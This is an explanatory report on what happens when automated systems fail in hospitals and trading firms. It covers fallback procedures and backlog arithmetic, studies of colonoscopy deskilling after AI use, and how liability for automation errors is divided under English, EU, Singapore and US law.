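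CME's decision to stay in Aurora was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Many trading firms keep their own computers beside CME's there and would have had to connect to the other site to trade. If only some firms had managed to connect, there would have been fewer orders in the market, and a single large one could have moved prices a long way. Moving back later would have interrupted trading again.

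An exchange can close during an outage because closing treats its customers more or less alike and keeps its records consistent. If it reopens without knowing which orders have traded, customers may not know what they own, and sorting that out can take longer than the outage. Closing still hurts firms that need to reduce a risky position, since they can't do so on that exchange. Exchanges sometimes halt trading deliberately, but firms can plan around a halt with a published end time more easily than around a repair.

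A hospital can turn away ambulances and postpone routine operations, but the patients already in its beds still need antibiotics, insulin and pain relief on time, so it has to keep treating them with incomplete information. It can switch to paper early, because an unnecessary hour on paper takes up staff time and adds some risk of copying errors but does not stop care.

For an exchange, the difficult part is deciding how long to wait for a repair before switching to the backup site. One simple rule is to wait as long as the switch would take, and then switch. If switching takes two hours, the exchange waits two hours and reopens after four at the latest, provided the backup works. Somebody who knew from the start that the repair would be slow would have switched immediately and reopened after two hours, so the rule never takes more than twice the best possible time. It also removes the temptation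 to wait for one more promised repair. A manager can still overrule it, but should have to write down why.

### How a backlog grows and clears

Suppose a central pharmacy receives 300 items an hour and its machine stops. If staff can process 120 an hour by hand, the backlog grows by 180 an hour and reaches 900 after five hours.

The machine then restarts and processes 400 items an hour. But 300 new ones still arrive each hour, so it clears only 100 of the old ones:

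900 ÷ (400 − 300) = 9 hours

The outage lasted five hours, but the pharmacy needs 14 to get back to normal. The recovery depends on the machine's spare capacity far more than on its total speed:

| Items the machine does per hour | Spare capacity per hour | Hours to clear 900 items |
|---|---|---|
| 310 | 10 | 90 |
| 350 | 50 | 18 |
| 400 | 100 | 9 |
| 600 | 300 | 3 |

A pharmacy whose machine is just fast enough for an ordinary day will take days to clear the backlog from one bad morning. If staff keep working by hand after the restart, they and the machine that fills 400 items an hour can together clear 220 backlogged items an hour and finish in about four hours. Staff would have to divide the queue carefully, because otherwise they and the machine might fill the same order.

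Each hour that staff wait for a repair instead of working by hand leaves 120 more items in the queue, and the machine will need another 1.2 hours to clear them.

The order of work matters too. If staff take the oldest items first, after five hours they will have finished 600 and will be working on orders that arrived three hours earlier. If they do urgent items first, and 100 of the 300 items arriving each hour are urgent, they can do all of those as they arrive, plus 20 others an hour. The queue after five hours is still 900, but it contains no urgent orders. Manual work does not have to match the machine's speed as long as staff can pick out the urgent orders, which is another reason to print the time of the next dose on every chart.

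### A fallback drill

A ward and its pharmacy can practise manual work on a quiet day with the electronic system still running, so a supervisor can stop the drill if a patient might be at risk. Trading firms can practise on a test system.

1. Tell one member of staff that the system has stopped, and time how long it takes to reach somebody who can order the switch. Then repeat the call with that person unavailable.
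2. Announce the switch and write down the time. From then on, everybody in the drill should use the paper record, because two active records will soon disagree.
3. Print or find the latest patient list. Check that it shows allergies, doses, frequencies and the last dose given, and note how old it is.
4. Open the cabinet with its key, or go to the emergency cart, and find several urgent medicines, including one from the refrigerator. Compare the stock with the count.
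5. Sort the waiting orders by when the patient needs them.
6. Prepare practice orders by hand for an hour, with a second person checking each against the original prescription. Count the finished items. This gives the real figure to use in place of 120, and it will also show whether staff still remember how to do the work.
7. Announce the end, enter the paper records in a practice copy of the system and look for differences.
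8. Correct whatever went wrong, give each correction to a named person, and run the next drill at night or at a weekend.

A trading firm's drill is shorter because people can't replace a program that sends thousands of orders. Staff stop the program, cancel its open orders and confirm the cancellations with each exchange. They then use the exchanges' records to work out what the firm owns, and telephone another broker to reduce any dangerous position. The drill should include rolling back the software while new orders are still arriving, because Knight made its problem worse when it attempted a repair this way.

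### Putting the handmade records back

When the electronic system comes back, staff have to copy prescriptions again, which can cause missed doses. In the same collection of abstracts, Walsh, Metaxa and Mehta followed 79 patients who moved from intensive care at King's to ordinary wards. The two areas used different prescribing systems, so staff had to prescribe every medicine again. In the first 24 hours, patients unintentionally missed 269 of 1,145 doses (23 percent). About a third of the missed doses were due before anyone had written the new chart. The study covered ordinary transfers rather than outages, but a ward that re-enters its prescriptions after downtime faces the same problem.

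Staff should start with whatever could hurt a patient in the next few hours:

1. Choose one time at which the ward returns to the electronic record. Keep new orders on paper until then.
2. Enter new allergies, and then every medicine that a doctor started, changed or stopped during the outage.
3. Enter the doses that patients received, with the time the nurse gave them and not the time of typing. If a 2 p.m. dose is missing from the record, the screen will show it as overdue and another nurse may give it again.
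4. Look for doses that fell due during the changeover, and ask a doctor or pharmacist whether the patient still needs them.
5. Have a second person compare each patient's paper chart with the screen before nurses rely on the screen. Keep the paper.
6. Count the medicines in the cabinet and correct its record before the next refill. In Riyadh, staff sometimes took a drug straight from the pharmacy in an emergency and later put the unused medicine in the cabinet without adding it to the count.
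7. Enter observations and notes that nobody needs immediately.

Staff need to take the same care before restarting the packaging machine. In the backlog example, 1,500 orders arrived during the five hours and staff filled 600 by hand. If the ordering software stored all 1,500 and nobody marks those 600 as complete, the machine will pack them a second time. Marking them at one minute each takes ten hours of staff time, so five people would need two hours. Staff can shorten this by scanning each order's barcode as they finish it, using a handheld device that stores the scans until the system returns. Without such a device, they can keep the completed order slips in one tray and work through them while the machine packs orders that arrived after the restart.

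## Keeping the skills that manual work requires

A fallback drill can show that staff have forgotten how to do the work by hand, but an hour of practice once or twice a year won't keep them good at it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this problem gets worse as machines get better. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

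### Bainbridge's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. People keep the rest, including taking over when the machine fails.
2. Skills fade without use. An operator who has only watched a machine for years may handle the process like a beginner, and knowledge that people rarely use is hard to recall.
3. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary work, because something has usually gone wrong already.
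4. People learn these skills by doing the work and seeing the results, so newcomers can't get them from a classroom.

Automation therefore leaves people the hardest cases and takes away the easy ones they used to practise on. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. She also reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would not have.

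Practice alone isn't enough, because even a skilled operator who takes over suddenly doesn't have a feel for what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Knight's technicians lacked this preparation when they had to find a fault in a router that was already trading.

The first premise has exceptions. An exchange can close during an outage, so nobody has to match orders by hand. Bainbridge herself recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. The second and fourth premises are claims about how people learn and forget, and the most direct medical tests of them come from studies of colonoscopy.

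### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021. It then turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

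The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the tool. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. With the tool on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 examinations. This was below the unaided rate before the tool arrived, though the difference could be due to chance.

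A commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him. Some later accounts overstate the strength of the study. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on skill loss and addiction as risks of AI, describes the colonoscopies as randomly assigned. The random assignment applied only to the days with and without AI after the tool had arrived, while the fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent is a before-and-after comparison.

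### What else could explain the fall

In the second period, the patients' median age was 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men, who have more adenomas. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones. Even if the share of older patients had dropped by ten percentage points, the detection rate would have fallen by only about two percentage points (0.10 × 20.8). Age alone therefore does not explain the result, but the reason for the examination was missing from the records in 37 percent of cases, so the patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for.

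Workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busy doctors may hurry, and the study had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their inspection. Budzyń and colleagues list both points as limitations.

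The study also included only 19 doctors, and a few of them account for much of the change. Detection fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, and the men's smaller fall could be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. The researchers accept that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high figure is followed by a more ordinary one.

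*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection, that two secondary measures did not fall significantly. This is only half convincing. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is similar to the main result, and the confidence interval for the change only just includes zero. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. If the loss is real, it may mostly affect less dangerous growths.

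The researchers argued that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. Their experience also makes a true loss of skill less likely, since three months of part-time AI use would probably not undo 28 years of practice. A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less focused without it. They cite an experiment on mammograms by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people detected less when they expected computer help. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tracked people's eyes as they watched colonoscopy videos and found less eye movement when the AI was on. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't show how people's eyes move once the AI is off.

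In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable reading, that doctors were shifting their effort to other parts of the examination. In reply to this and other criticism, three of the study's researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

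| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegians did about as well after they stopped using the tool as before they started. A moderate loss is still possible, because the trial's confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. The less experienced doctors seem to have lost nothing either, but they had gained about 17 months of experience by the third phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

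Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish effect might therefore be a habit that disappears once doctors stop using the tool.

A Japanese study makes this less certain. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) describes a centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. If working both with and without AI caused the Polish fall, a similar fall should have appeared in Japan. According to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies but was not randomised, and three years of ordinary improvement could again have hidden a small loss.

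On present evidence, experienced doctors therefore seem unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill, but a temporary drop in attention remains possible. In a review that also covered radiology, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Losing a skill, never learning it and leaning on the tool

People use the word deskilling for several problems that need different remedies. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) separates the loss of an existing skill from "never-skilling", in which trainees skip the basics, and "mis-skilling", in which they learn from the software's mistakes. The colonoscopy studies suggest adding reliance, which ends when the tool goes away. A department can tell the main ones apart by what happens to unaided work:

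- After the loss of a skill, results stay poor when the tool is gone, until people practise again. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, considers this the easiest problem to notice, because earlier results exist for comparison.
- With reliance, results are poor while the tool is in regular use and recover soon after it goes, without retraining.
- If trainees never learned the skill, they have no earlier results. The department has to compare them with people who trained without the tool.

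*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies by each of six newly trained doctors. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, and the three who had trained without it in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, perhaps because the alerts had taught them to look slowly. But with three doctors in each group, one unusually careful person could account for much of the difference.

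Small experiments have tested computer-assisted teaching in radiology. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes 12 residents learning to grade breast ultrasound scans. Those who learned with computer assistance scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, another review, reports that AI-based training helped medical students recognise hip fractures but made no significant difference for chest X-rays, where the students had practised on only 15 cases instead of 100.

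In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents scored the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays. When they could choose whether to use AI, they asked for its help in 70 percent of cases. Their errors fell when they used it, and they resisted its larger mistakes. But the experiment did not test whether months of using the AI would make them worse at scoring X-rays without it.

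The results are less encouraging in programming. *Brainrot* describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with an AI assistant understood the code less well and were worse at finding faults in it. One likely reason for the contrast is that a polyp detector shows trainees where to look but leaves them to examine the spot themselves, which gives them the practice and feedback that Bainbridge thought necessary. A programming assistant can instead supply the finished answer. Imaging software can help trainees learn if it marks scans that they also read. But if a hospital lets it clear routine scans alone, trainees may never see enough normal scans to learn to recognize them.

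### Pharmacists and traders

For pharmacists and traders, the argument relies much more on inference. Each pharmacist in the Michigan trials checked a few hundred vials at most, so the results can't show how years of automated dispensing affect a pharmacist's ability to spot a wrong tablet. The surgeon's remark that nurses would once have balked at Pablo Garcia's dose was an opinion, though a plausible one.

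Some skills are worth more effort to keep than others. Counting tablets is simple, and a pharmacist who hasn't done it for a year will be slow but can catch mistakes by counting again. Recognising an impossible dose is harder to relearn and matters every day, even when the machines are working. Pharmacists still practise it whenever they review an order, unless they have come to click through warnings and approvals out of habit.

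In trading, the skills that matter are recognising that a position makes no sense, finding the cause and closing the position safely. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its slow response may not have been due to lost skills. Experienced manual traders might have done no better. Today's traders may have lost their feel for the market, as some claim, but the cases in this report don't show whether they have.

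### Unaided sessions

Several doctors who wrote to the journal about the Polish study recommended regular sessions with the AI switched off. Levartovsky and Kopylov wanted them for trainees in particular, along with formal tests of competence. Van de Sande and colleagues added that hospitals should record results with AI separately from results without it.

These proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them is mixed. The Polish doctors already did almost half of their examinations without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. In Japan, results stayed stable under a similar arrangement. Unaided sessions can also harm patients. If the difference between aided and unaided detection in the Polish figures is real, then in every 100 examinations without AI, doctors would miss adenomas in about three patients that they would have found with it.

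Separate records are easy to keep, but they are of little use for judging one doctor. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a centre needs about 820 examinations in each period. A doctor who does 300 unaided examinations a year would take nearly three years to reach that number for one period, though a whole department can reach it much sooner.

### Simulation

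Practice on a simulator puts no patient at risk. For radiologists it is also easy to arrange, because reading an old scan with a known diagnosis is almost the same task as reading a new one. Reading 100 old scans every three months, at a minute each, takes less than seven hours a year. The set can include far more cancers than a radiologist would see in an ordinary week.

Bainbridge thought a crude simulator was enough for learning how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly required a realistic one. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't imagined, so she recommended teaching general methods of diagnosis. Trainees would practise on rare faults that the trainer knows about and they don't. A trading firm could do this by breaking one component of its test system and asking staff to find the fault.

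Simulation has a weakness because people concentrate when they know they are being tested. It can reveal that a radiologist no longer recognises a faint tumour. However, a radiologist who still can, but looks less carefully on an ordinary day, will pass.

### Reading first without AI

When radiologists record their own reading before seeing the software's, they practise on every case and find out immediately where the two differ. Their check also stays independent of the software. If recording a reading first adds 30 seconds to each mammogram, a unit that reads 5,000 a year spends about 42 extra hours a year. That seems a better use of time than occasional days of reading without the software, though long-term trials would have to confirm that it preserves skill.

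Making a first reading without AI suits still images better than live work. In colonoscopy, the AI marks the video while the doctor is looking, so a first pass without it would mean examining the bowel twice. Unaided sessions are more practical there. The method also fails if people just click through the first reading to reach the AI's answer.

### A second machine instead of the skill

Some organisations could buy a second, independent system instead of trying to preserve the manual skill. Bainbridge argued that when a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. This applies to order routing, where a separate program can disconnect a runaway router. The firm still needs people who can diagnose the fault, but they can do it after the trading has stopped.

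In a hospital, the second machine has to be independent in more than name. Suppose each of two dispensing systems is down for 10 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for:

10 × 10 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 0.011 hours, or 41 seconds

If a machine and its backup are each down for ten hours a year and fail independently, they will be down together for about 41 seconds a year. If a tenth of the outages come from a shared cause, such as a power cut or a faulty update to both, that rises to about an hour, nearly 90 times as long. Spending money on separate power, networks and suppliers is therefore worth more than buying a better second machine.

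Patients still need medicines during that hour, so the ward needs staff who can work by hand. These staff will have had even less practice than staff on a ward with one machine, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

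## Who answers for the harm

When a failure injures a patient or loses somebody's money, investigators have to work out what happened before anyone can divide the blame fairly. Much of the evidence can disappear within days as staff restart the machine, new logs overwrite old ones and the manufacturer installs an update. A site therefore needs to decide in advance what to save and who will save it.

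### What to preserve

- The software version and, for a learned model, a copy of its fitted weights. If only the manufacturer has the weights, the site should ask it in writing to keep them.
- The settings at the time, such as thresholds and order limits, with the dates of recent changes.
- The exact inputs, such as the original image file, or the order message and the prices the program was using.
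- The outputs, including scores too low to produce a flag.
- What each user could see. Citigroup's trader could see only 18 of the 711 warnings at a time, so a log listing them all would give the wrong impression.
- What each person did and when, including approvals, overrides and dismissed alerts.
- The bottles, vials and packages. A tear in the package was the only clue to the fenofibrate tablet that a robot dispensed as nifedipine.

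The clocks on different systems also have to agree. Inspectors at Vanderbilt could show that the right drug had become available ten minutes before the nurse took the wrong one. If the clocks on the ordering system and the cabinet had differed by fifteen minutes, nobody could have been sure which happened first.

Records also have to last until the harm is discovered. Under the EU's AI Act, hospitals using high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for mammography, since a cancer missed at screening may not show up for a year or more. High-frequency trading firms in the EU already have to keep their order records for five years.

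Investigators can rerun the same version of the software on the same inputs. If the output matches the original, they can change one thing at a time until the failure disappears. With a rule-based program, they can usually trace the failure to a line of code or a setting. With a learned model, they can find which part of an image changed the score, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the markers on chest X-rays, but there may be no faulty line of code to find. Some trading models keep learning while in use, so a firm that doesn't save each day's weights can't reproduce the previous day's decisions.

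A single error by a learned model also proves little. A tool with 90 percent sensitivity misses about one cancer in ten even when it works as advertised. To check whether it was doing worse, investigators could run the saved version on 100 scans from the same site with confirmed cancers. If the tool worked as advertised, they would expect about 10 misses, and chance would produce 20 or more in only about two of every thousand such tests.

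Firms need these records to bring claims as well as to defend against them. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* discusses an English case involving Denmark's tax authority and concludes that a business that can't explain its system's design will struggle to prove that fraudsters deceived the system.

### Who can claim from whom

A computer program can't be sued, so every claim is against a person or an organisation. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, uses a fictional dispute over autonomous systems to show how English courts might apply four existing kinds of claim:

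| Claim | Typical parties | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A hospital against a manufacturer, or an investor against a fund manager | The system or service fell short of what the contract promised |
| Negligence | A patient against a doctor, a hospital or a manufacturer | The defendant owed a duty of care, was careless and caused the harm |
| Product liability | A patient against a manufacturer | The product was defective and caused the harm, even if nobody was careless |
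| Contribution | A defendant who has paid, against others responsible for the same harm | The others should bear a share |

Suppose an English court awards a patient £1 million for a missed tumour and holds the hospital 60 percent responsible and the software's manufacturer 40 percent. The patient can collect the whole sum from the hospital, which then has to recover £400,000 from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, the hospital bears that share too. An employer normally pays for its employees' negligence at work, so a hospital radiologist or nurse seldom pays personally, though either can lose their licence.

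Lawyers still disagree about how these rules apply to AI. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, began consulting on a draft statement about liability under English law for harm caused by AI. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026), the aim was to address perceived uncertainty about who is liable and on what basis.

### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether a trade between two rule-based programs could legally count as a mistake.

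Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. Its quoting program copied prices from other exchanges and did about 98 percent of the market-making (continuously offering to buy and sell). On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The existing orders ran down over the next six days.

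On 19 April the nearly empty market distorted the exchange's calculations, so its software treated two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who had written most of the program, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, against a market price of about 0.04, so that it would keep running when there were too few orders.

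B2C2 sold 309 ether in 13 trades for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms stated that a filled order was irreversible. A risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that Quoine had not given users enough notice of this. Quoine therefore argued that the trades were void because the two customers had been mistaken about the price. Under Singapore law, such a mistake can void a contract if the other side knew about it. A court can also intervene if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably.

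Neither Boonen nor the customers knew about the trades as they happened. Four of the five judges held that, for deterministic programs, a court should look at the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the program until the trade. They asked whether Boonen had set the fallback knowing, or having reason to know, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he had meant to take advantage. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect his firm, and the majority saw no reason to disagree. They also thought the customers' mistake was about whether the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of the contract.

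Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Boonen had more or less answered this early the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine reverse the trades, since the mistake was obvious and nobody had suggested that a reversal would hurt B2C2 or anyone else who had relied on them. The majority replied that the traders had chosen to let their programs make contracts without a final human check, and that a court should not add one afterwards.

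Mance's approach gives the fairer result here, but it would be harder to apply when a price is 30 percent away from the market price than when it is 250 times too high. The majority's approach is more predictable, but it can favour a programmer who never considered who might accept a strange price over one who did. An exchange can avoid the problem by including a rule for cancelling trades in its contract, with a threshold like the 60 percent that US exchanges used after the flash crash.

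The court held Quoine liable for breach of contract but not for breach of trust. It left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

The ruling is harder to apply to learned models. The court defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input. A neural network with fixed weights can meet that definition, but its programmer may not know how it will respond to an unusual input. The court's reasoning depended on the software doing exactly what Boonen had programmed it to do, so that reasoning doesn't fit every system that meets the definition.

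### Tyndaris v MMWWVWM

A dispute in London seemed likely to test the law on learned models. Bloomberg's *Can You Sue a Robot When it Loses Your Fortunes?* called it the first known case of people going to court over investment losses caused by autonomous machines. In 2017, the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan had his company MMWWVWM (VWM) hire the fund manager Tyndaris to trade on signals from K1. This system, built by the Austrian company 42.cx, judged investors' mood from news and social media. Li committed $250 million of his own money to a $2.5 billion fund and borrowed the rest from Citigroup.

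On 14 February 2018 K1 ordered $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures, expecting the index to rise. Unexpectedly high inflation figures pushed it down instead. The fund had a stop-loss, an instruction to sell after a fall of 1.4 percent:

$1.5 billion × 1.4% = $21 million

The actual loss that day was $20.5 million, or about 8 percent of Li's own money. The index recovered within hours.

VWM stopped the trading, and Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. Li said he had been told that K1 would use deep learning to choose a stop-loss each day. Raffaele Costa, who ran Tyndaris, denied this and said he had told Li that people would set it. The founder of 42.cx told Bloomberg that K1 was not designed to set stop-losses. The two sides also disagreed about how thoroughly Tyndaris had tested K1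 on past data.

The case settled in May 2020, according to the law firm Collyer Bristow, so no court decided who was right. A judgment might not have helped much in other AI cases anyway, because the main dispute was over what a salesman had told a customer. Forecasts are often wrong, as K1's was, and Li had no guarantee of a profit.

Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) recommends that fund managers document how their system works, how they tested it and how far people supervise it. A sentence recording who set the stop-loss could have avoided much of this dispute. The article also considers the argument that an AI's independent decision breaks the chain of causation, so that the firm using it is not liable, but says courts are unlikely to accept this in the short term. That seems right, since a firm that chooses to let a program trade without approval can foresee that some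 trades will lose money, even if it can't predict which ones.

### Mock juries and missed scans

Medical imaging has even less case law. The two lawsuits over injuries during operations with the TruDi navigation system were unresolved when Reuters reported on them in 2026, and neither involves a radiologist reading a scan. No published judgment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have settled what happens when a radiologist misses something that AI flagged.

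In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a written case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Versions of the case differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had detected the problem. When the AI had detected it, 72.9 percent found against the radiologist, according to AZmed, a company that sells imaging AI. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI had correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

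Penn State reports that mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist for a wrong reading if the AI had made the same mistake. Yet the patient suffers the same harm in either case, and a second opinion from software that made the same mistake would not have helped.

Jurors were also more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports. The researchers used two rates. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of cleared scans that do show disease. For the imaginary batch of 1,000 scans at the start of this report, they are:

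false discovery rate = 95 false alarms ÷ 140 flags = about 68 percent

false omission rate = 5 missed cases ÷ 860 cleared scans = about 0.6 percent

A juror who knows that two in three of an AI tool's flags are false will more easily understand why a careful radiologist dismissed one. A hospital that has tested the tool locally will have better figures to give jurors than the manufacturer's.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment on whether the radiologist's way of working also matters. Its 282 participants judged a radiologist who had used AI and missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75 percent found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53 percent if the radiologist had read it twice. With about 140 people in each group, the margin of error on the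 difference is roughly 11 percentage points, so the 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, told Radiology Business that hospitals could use such results when buying AI, designing workflows or deciding whether to settle a case. Hospitals should be careful in doing so, because the participants read a short summary on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. In England, a judge normally decides medical negligence claims without a jury.

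These results could also make radiologists more defensive. If disagreeing with a flag is legally dangerous, the safest course is to act on every flag. In the imaginary batch, 95 healthy people would then have further tests to protect the radiologist from blame. Reading a scan twice, the first time before seeing the AI's answer, is a better form of protection because it may also catch errors. But a hospital that only wants to look diligent could record two readings without giving anyone enough time to do them.

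### The law in Europe

A new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive covers software explicitly, whether it is part of a device or runs in the cloud. A patient injured by defective imaging software does not have to prove that its manufacturer was careless.

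The patient still has to show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A missed tumour alone doesn't prove a defect, just as it doesn't prove that the tool was underperforming. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules could matter a great deal for learned models, since the manufacturer usually has the weights and the test results.

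A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that its updates introduce after the sale, or for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Liability would be harder to establish when a threshold no longer suits a hospital's upgraded X-ray machines, as in Scotland, because the court would have to decide whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the upgrade or the hospital should have tested for its effects.

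The directive lets people claim compensation for injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses, so neither Li nor Knight's shareholders could have used it.

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but doesn't itself provide compensation. Its duties for high-risk systems include keeping logs, allowing effective human oversight and making users aware of automation bias. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Trading algorithms are not on the high-risk list.

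The delay also affects claims for compensation. Under the new directive, a patient who shows that a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement can benefit from a presumption that it was defective. Until August 2028, patients will have to rely on existing medical device rules to show this, rather than on the AI Act's high-risk duties.

### The law in the United States

American patients mostly sue under state law, because federal device law does not give them a right to sue. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed such claims over a device that had reached the market through the 510(k) pathway. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it barred most claims over devices that had passed the stricter premarket approval process. Most AI devices come through 510(k), so their manufacturers usually can't use the FDA's decision to block a lawsuit.

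The patient still has to prove negligence or a defect, and courts in different states have not agreed on whether software sold by itself counts as a product. The manufacturer may argue that it only had to warn the doctor, who was responsible for deciding whether to rely on the tool. If the software was meant to help a doctor who was likely to miss something, that argument puts much of the risk back on the doctor.

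In trading, regulators can punish a firm even when no customer sues. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for poor controls, and British regulators fined Citigroup for the same reason. These fines were not compensation for other investors.

### Should the last user take the blame?

There are good reasons to hold the last human user responsible. A nurse at the bedside or a radiologist reading a scan may be the only person able to stop a particular error. The manufacturer doesn't know the patient and can't tell that a dose is wrong for a child who weighs 38.5 kg. People who expect no consequences may also stop checking, which is why Dratsch recommends making users feel accountable for their decisions. If everyone can blame somebody else's software, the patient may have nobody to claim compensation from.

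But holding someone responsible improves checking only if they can realistically find the error. In the eye-tracking experiment, radiologists missed about 60 percent of cancers when the AI wrongly cleared the scan. If most competent people would make the same mistake, punishing one of them will do little to prevent the next mistake. Safety investigators sometimes use a substitution test, in which they ask whether a similarly trained colleague would have acted the same way in the same conditions. Fear of punishment also discourages staff from reporting errors, and hospitals depend on those reports to find faults.

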